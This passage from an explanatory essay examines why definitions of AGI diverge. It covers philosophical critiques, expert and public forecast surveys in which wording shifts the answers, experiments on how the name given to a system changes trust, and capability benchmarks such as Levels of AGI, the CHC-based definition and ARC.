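| Years 8 to 15 | Most tasks; all cognitive tasks | 2/3 | 44% |
| After year 15 | All three | 1 | 0 |

Random pairs of speakers disagree 44% of the time for twelve years. If AI had matched people at all five tasks in the same year, the same speakers, using the same definitions, would all have switched from no to yes together, without any period of disagreement.

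The LessWrong response gives a plausible reason why so few people expected the long version. In people, the abilities that different definitions mention tend to go together. Someone who can do original research in physics can usually also learn a new office system and remember what happened last week, so it makes little difference which ability one tests. AI systems, however, can have some of these abilities without the others.

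The model assumes that speakers never change their definitions, but as systems improve, some people require more of them and others require less. If enough people require more, *p* could stay near one half indefinitely. The model also treats everyone as certain, although many people would say "sort of". Finally, it assumes that people talk to random strangers, but two employees of the same AI company may agree nearly all the time and then misunderstand a civil servant completely.

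The most important omission is that people can agree about a system while disagreeing about what the word means. Before year 3, all the speakers say no, but to three different questions. They could sign a joint forecast about AGI and discover years later that they had predicted different things. A low rate of disagreement therefore does not prove that speakers mean the same thing, and the disagreements that appear later are at least visible.

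### The No Free Lunch theorem

Some critics go further than Toner and argue that no definition of AGI could succeed. One of their arguments uses the No Free Lunch theorem, by which every learning method does equally well on average across all possible problems, if each problem is given the same weight.

A small example shows why. A machine has to learn a rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each of three objects, A, B and C. It sees the correct answers for A and B and must guess the answer for C. There are eight possible rules. Whatever the machine sees for A and B, exactly two rules fit, one giving C a 0 and the other a 1. So any strategy guesses correctly for four of the eight rules.

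Now suppose only two rules ever occur in the machine's world, all 0s and all 1s. Repeating the answer the machine saw for A and B is always right, and guessing the opposite is always wrong. The theorem no longer applies, because some problems never come up and a good method can exploit this.

The theorem is therefore a serious objection to defining AGI as a system that can solve every possible problem, and Togelius uses it only against that definition. He then says that human thinking covers a rather limited part of possible cognition and moves on to definitions based on human abilities, which he criticizes for other reasons.

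Human work is nothing like a random sample of all possible problems. Invoices resemble one another, and customers complain about similar things. People also already do this work, and their brains are subject to the same mathematics, so the theorem can't rule out a system that does it.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues also apply the theorem only to definitions that cover anything computable. They reject definitions limited to human abilities because such definitions aren't really general and so contradict the name. They argue that people seem general only because they can't see their own blind spots. For example, Magnus Carlsen is the best human chess player, but he is bad at chess compared with an ordinary chess program.

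Hassabis, supported by Elon Musk, replied in December 2025 that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that a brain is general because it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people never have enough of any of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

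Goldfeder and colleagues may well be right about people, but their objection is to the word "general" more than to any of the definitions. In ordinary use, "general" doesn't have to mean "covering everything"; a general store doesn't sell everything. They fault four of the seven definitions they list as failures for this kind of inconsistency. One of the four uses the wording of OpenAI's charter, and they object to it because economically valuable tasks are only a subset of all tasks. But a definition can cover a subset of tasks and still be clear about which systems meet it.

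In their view, two more definitions fail because they are not feasible. Legg and Hutter's covers all computable environments, but the one from the Google DeepMind scheme requires human-level performance only on "a wide range of tasks". The theorem gives no reason to think this is impossible, because a wide range is not infinite.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a specialist will beat a generalist with the same resources, and that the same AI should not do both protein folding and laundry. Even if they are right, this doesn't affect the labour definition, which compares the system with human workers, not with the best possible machine for each job. A generalist that was second to a specialist machine at every job could still replace many people.

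Proponents of Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which they offer as a better target for research, anticipate the objection that the dispute over "AGI" is only semantic. They respond that the name of a field's goal affects what people try to build, and that "general" encourages them to imitate humans when they could aim at something better. This is an argument about research priorities.

### Defining the work and the workers

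Togelius objects to the labour definition because the economy keeps changing. Spellchecking and typesetting used to be jobs, as was copying books by hand before the printing press. Machines took over these tasks and people found others. He argues that if AGI means a system that does most economically important tasks, civilisation has already reached it several times.

This is too hasty, because his definition requires one system to do 90% of the tasks. The printing press replaced scribes but not farmers, lawyers or cooks. In the history he describes, many machines appeared over centuries, and each took over a few kinds of work.

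His better objection is that a list of tasks fixed at a certain date, such as January 2025, would be oddly short-lived, though he concedes it would be "a viable definition of something." But a dated list would be no worse than the fixed basket of goods that economists price to measure inflation. People's shopping habits change, so economists revise the basket and say when they did.

The other option is to require the system to do every task that ever becomes valuable. Togelius is right that nobody could test this, since it would take decades. So the labour definition needs a date, and the date limits what people can infer when a system meets the definition. For example, a system could do 90% of the work of 2025 while people earned their living from work that didn't exist then.

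The human side of the comparison is also hard to define. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "human-level" has no fixed meaning because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks, way of adding up a person's abilities, or limit on time or money. He calls the phrase a sociological comparison rather than a definition.

A commenter on the LessWrong response illustrates the problem by asking when humans became able to design a rocket to the moon. The usual answer is the 1960s. But Stone Age people had much the same brains, so perhaps they already had the ability and lacked only the right surroundings. Or perhaps humans still can't do it, because no one alone in a room with a notepad could produce a working design. All three answers are reasonable, and each suggests a different way to judge an AI.

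Majumdar proposes making every claim about AGI relative to four things: a family of tasks, a distribution that weights the tasks, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as computing power and time. Without these, he says, the claim that a system is AGI is undefined rather than false.

His argument often works better as a list of what a definition must specify than as a proof that no definition is possible. For the labour definition, the tasks could be the paid computer work of a given year, weighted by the hours people spend on it. The measure could be whether a client accepts the result, and the budget could be the wage of the person who does the job now. Each choice is open to dispute, but people make similar choices whenever they set a professional exam. They can also account for variation among people by choosing a percentile of human performance as the standard.

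Majumdar also proves that a system can lose its status as AGI if the weights of the tasks change. He says arbitrarily small changes are enough, but his theorem covers only changes larger than the share of failures that the definition allows. If a definition requires success on 90% of the work and a system succeeds on 95%, more than five percentage points of the weight must move from tasks it can do to tasks it can't before it stops qualifying. A tiny change can disqualify only a system that barely meets the threshold, as it could a student who barely passed an exam.

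The paper also shows that no computer procedure can correctly certify, in every case, whether a system is AGI. This resembles well-known theorems about programs. For example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever stop running, but engineers still test programs. The result limits how certain anyone could be that a system meets a definition of AGI, but it doesn't invalidate the definition.

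### Essentially contested concepts

The philosopher W. B. Gallie thought that some concepts, mostly from politics, art and morality, are essentially contested. People who understand them still disagree about how to apply them, because the concepts combine a description with a value judgement. Two people can agree on every fact about a country's elections and still disagree about whether it is a democracy, if one cares more about majority rule and the other about minority rights.

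*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applies Gallie's idea to AGI. "Intelligence" is a term of praise, it has many parts, people revise it when new cases turn up, and rival users know that others use it differently. The paper leaves open whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions, in particular whether rival users recognise a common example of what they are arguing about. It concludes only that more evidence about capabilities will not end the dispute.

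That conclusion seems right for some of the disagreement, since we can't test whether learning quickly matters more than doing paid work well. But other parts look more like ordinary vagueness. If two people both care about paid work, and one sets the bar at 80% of it and the other at 90%, they don't have different values, and their disagreement may resolve with time. The obvious candidate for a common example is the human being, although Goldfeder and colleagues would reject even that.

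Contested concepts also tend to survive. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) mentions privacy, which some scholars consider essentially contested. Those scholars think the lack of agreement is an advantage because it lets the concept adapt to new technology. Nobody proposes to drop the word. When people need to decide a particular case, they write a narrower rule for it. So Gallie's idea is a good reason not to wait for a natural consensus on AGI, but it does little to justify abandoning the term.

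### AGI as the goal of research

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that AGI should not be the "north-star goal" of AI research, the single distant aim that gives the whole field its direction. They describe six traps in setting research goals and think that talk of AGI makes all of them worse.

Critics of the term "AGI" warn that it creates an illusion of consensus, because researchers use the same word and assume they have the same aim. They also say it encourages bad science, since any experiment can seem to support a claim about AGI that doesn't specify what would count against it. They warn too that researchers present value judgements about which abilities matter as purely technical, and that money and luck, rather than merit, can make a goal popular. One of their examples is OpenAI's emphasis on economically valuable work.

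Their most original point concerns "generality debt", which builds up when researchers appeal to generality to put off deciding what a system is for. "Generality" has at least eight meanings in machine learning, including doing many kinds of task, coping with unfamiliar data, and accepting many kinds of input, so someone who promises a general system may not have decided which of these to deliver. Such a system is also hard to test, because engineers normally check a product under its standard operating conditions, and a system for any task in any environment has none. The last trap is that a few wealthy companies and a narrow range of disciplines set a goal that is supposed to affect everyone.

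They recommend setting more goals, making them more specific, and including more people in choosing them. They also consider the objection that researchers could keep AGI as the goal and define it better. They credit the Google DeepMind scheme with avoiding the illusion of consensus, and they say they cannot rule out that such efforts will succeed. But they think that AGI attracts people because it offers one vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the word is now too closely associated with hype for careful definitions to fix it.

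The case for specific goals is strong, but it is harder to show how much of the harm comes from the term "AGI". Researchers pursue high test scores even in fields where nobody mentions AGI, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves say that AGI aggravates existing problems. They support this with examples and argument rather than a comparison of research with and without the goal. If the field must have an overall aim, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings, which is admirable but at least as open to interpretation as AGI.

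Their argument also mostly doesn't apply to the use of "AGI" as shorthand. Someone could think building AGI is a foolish aim for science and still need a word for what several large companies are trying to build.

### AGI as a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, May 2025) that even an agreed definition would not make AGI an important event. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), where both had affiliations, summarised their view that AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor contrasted AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could miss the explosion and the weapon changed the world at once. They think AGI would have neither property.

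Their main reason is that new technology takes a long time to spread. Firms have to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to adapt the law. Electricity and computing took decades to have their full effect. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%, and it was extraordinary because it lasted so long. On this view, few people outside a laboratory would see any immediate change when it finished a very capable system.

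They also distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is what people allow it to do. Amodei's description of "powerful AI", for instance, includes the ability to prove unsolved theorems, but it also includes ordering materials and directing experiments, which require someone's permission. Declaring that AGI has arrived does not establish whether a system has that permission.

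Finally, they argue that every kind of definition fails. Definitions based on a system's inner workings are hard to check. Those based on tests reward systems that are good at tests. Those based on effects, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, describe the state of the world as much as the AI. For example, whether a system outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether it is allowed to run large experiments on people, which it shouldn't be. They conclude that we could recognise AGI only in retrospect.

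A term can be useful even if we can only apply it in retrospect. Economists usually declare a recession months after it has begun, and "recession" is still a useful word. But it would be a poor trigger for an emergency measure that had to start on the first day, and Narayanan and Kapoor object to using "AGI" as that kind of trigger. There are also ways to assess a system that fall between a laboratory test and waiting for the whole economy to be transformed. An employer can give a system real work for a few months and compare it with the staff, much as firms do with new recruits.

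The sharpest reply comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop, and that the resulting systems will invalidate estimates of what AI can't do. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they could be wrong about this and want early warning if AI starts to improve itself. But they point out that definitions of AGI don't capture self-improvement. A system might automate AI research without being able to do most other jobs, or the reverse. If the AI Futures Project is right, the event to watch for is the automation of AI research, and "AGI" is a confusing name for it.

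Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a declaration of AGI would have no implications at all is too strong. People can attach consequences to a word by agreement, as OpenAI and Microsoft did in their contract. In the joint essay with their opponents six months later, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that the world would not stay normal if strong AGI came within a decade. They evidently think that some thresholds would matter, but they object to treating a company's announcement as proof that the world has crossed one.

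### AGI as a political promise

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender call the term a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. They think this vagueness helps the people raising money on that promise avoid being accountable for it. They also argue that the promise draws attention and public spending away from present problems. For example, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said there was no need to worry about the climate effects of AI because AGI would solve climate change.

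They also say that promises of AGI influence policy, helping to motivate both Stargate, the large investment in AI infrastructure announced at the White House in January 2025, and a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI that the House of Representatives had recently passed. They show that powerful people were making grand claims about AGI at the time, but not how much those claims affected the decisions, which also had ordinary commercial and political motives.

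Several of their examples don't depend on the term "AGI". California's governor suggested that "AI" could help solve traffic and homelessness, and the investor Marc Andreessen said that "AI" would crash wages and make goods almost free. People made such promises before "AGI" was popular and could keep making them without it. But an undefined term does make a failed promise easier to excuse. If someone promises that AGI will cure a disease by 2035 and it doesn't, they can say the system wasn't really AGI.

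The AI Now Institute, which describes AGI as "the argument to end all arguments", thinks that people who warn of catastrophe have helped give AGI this importance, as its supporters have, by reinforcing the same picture of a supremely capable machine. This may be true, but it has no bearing on whether the warnings are correct.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes the political objection more precise. Whoever sets the accepted definition of AGI also decides when people can say it has arrived, which can affect share prices, regulation and public research budgets. A definition that a company profits from is a doubtful public standard, like a safety rule written by the firm that has to obey it, even though the profit doesn't make the definition false. Changing the word would not remove this problem, because someone would still have to decide when a system met the new definition.

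## Surveys and experiments in which the wording changes the answer

Surveys of AI researchers show how much a forecast can change when the definition changes. A survey can randomly give each researcher one of two definitions. The two groups are then alike on average, so a large difference between their answers must come from the questions.

AI Impacts, a research group, has run such a survey four times since 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the third, from October 2023, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to researchers who had published the year before at any of six leading AI venues, such as the NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and offered them $50 to take part. About 15% of those they reached (2,778 people) responded.

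### Every task and every occupation

Neither of the survey's two main questions uses the term "AGI". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the survey's first edition, defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to capture the familiar ideas of "human-level AI" and "general AI". HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

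The other question is about the full automation of labour (FAOL). An occupation is fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", and FAOL arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable". The instructions for both questions were to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption. According to the LessWrong post *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, each participant got only one of the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile the two. In 2023 the HLMI forecast used answers from 1,714 people and the FAOL forecast used answers from 774.

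Each participant gave three pairs of a year and a probability, for example 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. That year is not the same as the median researcher's guess, and a minority of sceptics can make it much later. If a fifth of respondents thought the event practically impossible, the rest would have to average 62.5% before the overall average reached 50%.

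The table gives the results for all four editions. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article about the newest edition. AI Impacts collected those answers in December 2024 but published them only in 2026.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
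| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

These dates are in the wrong order. Every occupation is made up of tasks. A surgeon, for example, examines patients, operates and explains the risks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation. HLMI therefore seems to guarantee FAOL, so FAOL should be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year. The researchers' answers in every edition imply that it is less likely.

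The gap also appears in the early part of the forecasts, so it doesn't come only from a few extreme sceptics. In 2023 the researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, four years away, and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037, 14 years away. They gave HLMI a 50% chance within 24 years and FAOL a 50% chance within 93 years. FAOL was thus between three and four times as distant as HLMI at both points. In the 2024 results the gap was fewer years, but FAOL was still about four times as far away.

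### Possible explanations for the gap

Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the answers differ so much, but they suggest several possibilities. One is that people asked about occupations imagined employers actually replacing their staff, even though the question told them to consider only feasibility. This is plausible, because "occupations" brings real workers to mind more readily than "every task" does. It would also make the answers less strange. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether researchers really expect people to build AI that is better at everything and then leave it unused for several generations. If respondents were thinking about adoption, they may simply have expected employers and governments to be slow to adopt it.

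Another possibility is that people think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The survey offers some evidence against this. Before answering the FAOL question, participants named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and the most common category was computing and mathematics, followed by science. Healthcare, which includes hands-on jobs such as surgery and nursing, came third, followed by management and the arts. People who saw manual skill as the main obstacle would presumably have named more plumbers and electricians. In separate questions, researchers also expected AI to be able to wire a new house sooner than it could prove theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal.

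The naming exercise may have affected the answers. Participants who got the FAOL question had also just considered when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. Someone who has spent several minutes thinking about difficult jobs may well give a later date than someone who goes straight to a general question.

Finally, only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Some FAOL respondents may have allowed for wars or other disasters, but this would explain most of the 69-year gap only if they thought a long interruption was quite likely.

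Random assignment therefore shows that the two sets of questions produced different forecasts, but it doesn't show that the words "task" and "occupation" were responsible. AI Impacts could test this by asking the HLMI question after the same list of jobs, or by adding the assumption about science to the FAOL question. So far it has prioritized comparing results across years. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says almost all the questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022. According to Portfolio, the newest edition still left the gap unexplained.

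The experiment also can't show which date is more accurate. The two forecasts conflict, so either the HLMI date is too early, the FAOL date is too late, or both. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes combining the answers into a single estimate, partly because two separate results are hard to summarise. The combined figure may be more accurate if the errors run in opposite directions. But a reader who sees only that figure won't know that researchers gave incompatible answers to two similar questions, which is a good reason to be cautious about either forecast.

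Wording can also decide whether a forecast has come true. In 2023 the researchers gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. The question required the AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans". On a strict reading, a proof guided by a mathematician wouldn't count, even if the AI produced most of it.

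### Differences that the definition does not explain

Forecasts can change substantially even when the definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked half their participants how likely high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was within 10, 20 and 40 years, and asked the other half how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Participants given fixed years put the 50% point 34 years away, while those given fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. Participants were randomly assigned to the two versions, so the change of format alone doubled the estimated wait. The 17-year difference is much smaller than the gap between forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL), but it is bigger than most of the changes between survey editions that make headlines.

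Answers also depend on who responds. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. The sample was a more obvious problem in an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that 72 of that survey's 170 respondents came from a conference on AGI, where the response rate was 64%, compared with 31% overall. These delegates also tended to predict earlier dates than the other respondents. People who attend a conference on AGI probably think it is more achievable than their colleagues do.

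Müller and Bostrom's survey is also hard to compare with the later ones because it used the name HLMI for something easier. Their questionnaire, in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), required machines only to do most professions as well as a typical person, whereas AI Impacts requires them to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* points out that the less demanding definitions in earlier surveys should lead to earlier forecasts, other things being equal. On a chart of all the "HLMI" forecasts, a change in the line may reflect a change in opinion, in the definition, or in who answered.

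Different groups can give very different answers to the same question. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with staff at Anthropic and found that 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Wording can't explain this gap, although the two groups may have had different discoveries in mind.

Their question about jobs is harder to interpret. Over half the Anthropic staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030. Both groups saw the same wording but answered about different jobs, since an Anthropic employee probably spends most of the day at a computer and a care worker doesn't. They could give very different answers even if they agreed completely about what AI would be able to do in 2030.

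Even when given a definition, people in the same profession can disagree about whether AGI exists. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. Given this definition, 22.3% said AGI already existed, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. If the rest all thought it didn't exist yet, two respondents picked at random would disagree about 35% of the time. "Wide range" and "well-trained" are vague enough to allow this, though the researchers may also have disagreed about what current systems can do.

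The same survey defined artificial superintelligence as a system well beyond the best human experts in a wide range of intellectual fields, and only 5.9% said such a system existed. The higher threshold reduced the number of people saying yes from about 23 to about six. The sample is small, but the same researchers answered both questions, so differences between groups can't explain the drop.

### Forecasts with other thresholds

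Some forecasters avoid vague words by listing tests. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, has separate questions about "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system". To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person in conversation, and a test of working out what pronouns refer to. It must also do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. To meet the criteria in the other question, a system must pass a longer and harder Turing test, score highly on academic and programming questions, and be able to assemble a model car from instructions.

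In July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed forecasts of August 2028 for the weaker version of its AGI question and October 2032 for the stronger one. Each had between 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters. Much of the four-year difference probably reflects the stronger version's harder requirements, including robotics, but Metaculus didn't assign people to questions at random, so the two groups may also differ.

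Lists like these make it easier to agree on whether a system qualifies, but it is less clear what else would follow if it did. A machine that can assemble a model car and pass an exam may not be able to do most people's jobs. A system that can do most office work might never meet the criteria because nobody trains it to play *Montezuma's Revenge*.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs a regular expert panel called LEAP, tied its definition more closely to job performance. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The median expert's date for this, assuming it happens, was 2050. The median for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually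 accurate predictions, was 2047.

The assumption makes these dates earlier. Suppose an expert thinks AGI has an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, an even chance of arriving by 2050. The expert's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is then 40%, so the date by which they think AGI is 50% likely is later than 2050. An article that reports "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive before 2100.

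The FRI experts' date for AGI, 2050, is later than the 2042 that AI Impacts reported for HLMI, even before allowing for the 20%. This is surprising because FRI's definition leaves out physical work, while HLMI covers every task, so one would expect FRI's version of AGI to arrive first. FRI's requirement that AI beat a very good professional may explain some of this, because AI Impacts didn't specify how good its "human workers" were. But the two surveys also questioned different people in different years and combined their answers differently, so nobody can say how much of the difference comes from the definitions.

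A further complication is that FRI's question is about what the panellists will say. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the forum post that presented the panel, FRI first reported an earlier result of this kind as a simple probability. FRI then corrected its account to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario.

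This isn't the same as a 23% chance of rapid progress, because an expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would see no chance of a majority choosing it. The AGI question is about a majority, which avoids that confusion. But its answer still depends on how panellists will interpret the definition decades from now, as well as on what AI can do by then.

Another FRI study, with the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities, described possible futures instead of naming a threshold. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* reports that the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters. On average, the economists gave a 47% chance to "moderate" progress by 2030, in which AI can run semi-autonomous laboratories, write high-quality novels and complete complex projects under supervision. They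 gave a 14% chance to "rapid" progress, in which AI can do years of research in days and act as independently as a chief executive.

Descriptions like these are much clearer to respondents than "AGI", but each one combines several abilities that may not develop at the same time. If AI can do years of research in days but still needs constant supervision in business, respondents will have to decide which scenario is closer. Such cases are likely because AI progress is uneven.

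### Experiments on names alone

All these surveys gave people a definition or a description, but in ordinary conversation people often hear only a name. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues tested whether the name alone affects what people think of a system. They recruited native English speakers online, most of them from the United Kingdom.

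In the first experiment, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, chosen at random, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model". With no other information about the system, they rated how complex, familiar and controllable it seemed, among other qualities. People who saw "artificial intelligence" thought the system was less controllable and more humanlike than those who saw "computer program" did. They also thought it was more capable in general than those who saw "algorithm" or "machine learning" did.

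The choice of term accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed, but only 18% in how generally capable it seemed and 11% in how complex it seemed. People who saw the same term still disagreed a good deal.

The same participants also said whether the system or a person would be better at each of 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather, diagnosing mental illness and evaluating job interviews. Their answers varied greatly from task to task, but not significantly with the term used for the system. Langer and colleagues suggest that an explicit comparison with people may lead participants to treat every term as "not a human". If so, the term may matter less when a question specifies the task and what the system is being compared with than when it asks about the system's general potential. That would help the case for replacing "AGI" with more specific claims, but the experiment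 didn't test it directly.

The second experiment, with 622 people, used two scenarios from an earlier study. In one, a system assigned maintenance work in a factory, and in the other, it judged customer service staff by analysing their calls. Each participant read one scenario, in which the decision-maker was either a human manager or a system with one of six names. Overall, participants rated an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" as fairer and more trustworthy than "artificial intelligence", although the scenarios were otherwise identical. The wording showed no effect on answers to a longer set of questions about the justice of the procedure.

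No name was best for everything. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the most favourable ratings for judging staff but the least favourable for assigning maintenance work. The name also affected whether the result of the earlier study held up, which was that trust did not differ significantly between a human manager and an algorithm that assigned work. Langer and colleagues found the same when they called the system a "computer program" or a "robot", but when they called it an "algorithm", an "automated system" or "artificial intelligence", people trusted it significantly less than a human manager.

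These results show that a name can change people's impressions, but not which impression is accurate. Participants had no system to inspect, so nobody could check whether the people who trusted the "algorithm" more were right. The experiments didn't include the terms "AGI" or "superintelligence". Those terms might have stronger effects because they sound more impressive, or weaker ones because fewer people recognise them.

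Ratings of trust and complexity also don't show what people think a term means. Langer and colleagues asked participants to explain their term in their own words but left the answers out of the paper. A similar question about "AGI" would test understanding better than Todd's figure of 10%, which covers only how many people know what the letters stand for. Someone who knows that might still think AGI means a conscious robot. Researchers could also describe several systems, such as a chatbot that drafts letters or a program that can do any office job, and ask people which count as AGI. The answers would show whether the public shares a meaning, and whether the companies, researchers and governments that use the term would recognise it.

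## Ability tests and the claims that AGI has arrived

One way to avoid arguing about a word is to replace it with a test. In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test for machine intelligence instead of defining "intelligent". Brockman told Stratechery that he thinks Turing was smart to sidestep the definition.

A system can pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure. By 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could imitate a person in short conversations, but it still made mistakes no person would make, such as miscounting the letters in a simple word, according to Infobae's *El desafío de medir la verdadera inteligencia artificial general pone a prueba* (2025). Researchers have tried three other ways to measure general intelligence: ranking systems against skilled adults, adapting the tests psychologists give people, and measuring how efficiently a system learns.

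### Levels of AGI

The Google DeepMind scheme comes from "Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and colleagues. It is a grid that rates systems on breadth and performance. The performance levels rise from emerging (equal to an unskilled person) through competent (the 50th percentile of skilled adults), expert (the 90th) and virtuoso (the 99th) to superhuman (better than everybody).

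The comparison group changes with the task. A system has to match the median translator at translation and the median accountant at tax returns. Nobody is in the top half of every skilled group, so a system that reached the competent level on every task would already have a wider range of skills than any person.

Because the scheme requires only "a wide range" of tasks, the same results can put a system at different levels. Suppose a system beats half of skilled adults at 60% of the tasks on a list and beats only unskilled adults at the rest. The system is competent AGI if "a wide range" means more than half the list, but only emerging AGI if the phrase means 80%.

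According to Todd, even the paper's 2025 update placed the best systems at the emerging level. In 2026 Google DeepMind also proposed a "cognitive taxonomy" of ten mental faculties, which Kahn covered in March. A fixed list of faculties defines some of what the levels leave undefined, and another group of researchers had already tried such a list.

### Ten abilities borrowed from psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) has more than 20 authors, including Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus. They define AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. To measure this, they use Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's scores on many different tests rise and fall together. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and those into narrower ones such as induction and associative memory.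 Designers of most major clinical intelligence tests have relied on it since around 2000.

The ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each counts for up to 10% of the total score, and 100% represents the human level. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Todd notes that GPT-5 came close to the human level in knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics but fell far short in speed, memory, vision and hearing. In early 2026 he expected newer models to do better, especially at memory with a good harness, but doubted that any would reach 100%.

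A total like this can hide a complete failure in one ability. One system could score full marks on nine abilities and zero on storing long-term memories, while another scores nine out of ten on everything, and both would get 90%. The second would be slightly below the human standard throughout, but the first might write an excellent contract on Monday and have to be told again on Tuesday who the client is. GPT-5 did score zero for storing long-term memories.

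One remedy is to multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root instead of adding them up. The even system still gets 90%, but the forgetful one gets zero. This penalizes gaps too heavily, since GPT-5 and a pocket calculator would both get zero. Publishing all ten scores is more informative. *A Definition of AGI* does this in a chart for GPT-4 and GPT-5, but ten separate scores don't give a single date for AGI's arrival.

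Human tests also rely on the fact that certain abilities tend to occur together in people. A person with a huge vocabulary has usually read a lot and can usually reason well, so a psychologist can infer a lot from a short test. A language model may have the vocabulary without the rest, so its score is good evidence about the ability tested but much weaker evidence about anything else. Todd similarly suspects that even a score of 100% wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some of the missing abilities will be hard to test.

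Still, a percentage on a published scale is better than one with no scale. R&D World reported that Brockman said in spring 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there", but nobody could check that figure or tell what the remaining 20 to 30% was.

### Measuring how fast a system learns

François Chollet thinks it is a mistake to equate intelligence with skill, because developers can give a system skill by training it on enough data. Suppose two students reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after ten games and the other after 10,000. They would get the same mark in an exam, but measured by skill gained per game, the first student is a thousand times as efficient a learner. Chollet's measure works on this principle, but also accounts for what each learner knew beforehand and how different the new task is from familiar ones.

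In 2019 he published a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus or ARC, to test this. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People solve most of them easily. Infobae reports that an OpenAI model eventually beat the human average, though it used an enormous amount of computing power. Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation then released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, on which the best AI had scored only 16% by September 2025, compared with 60% for people.

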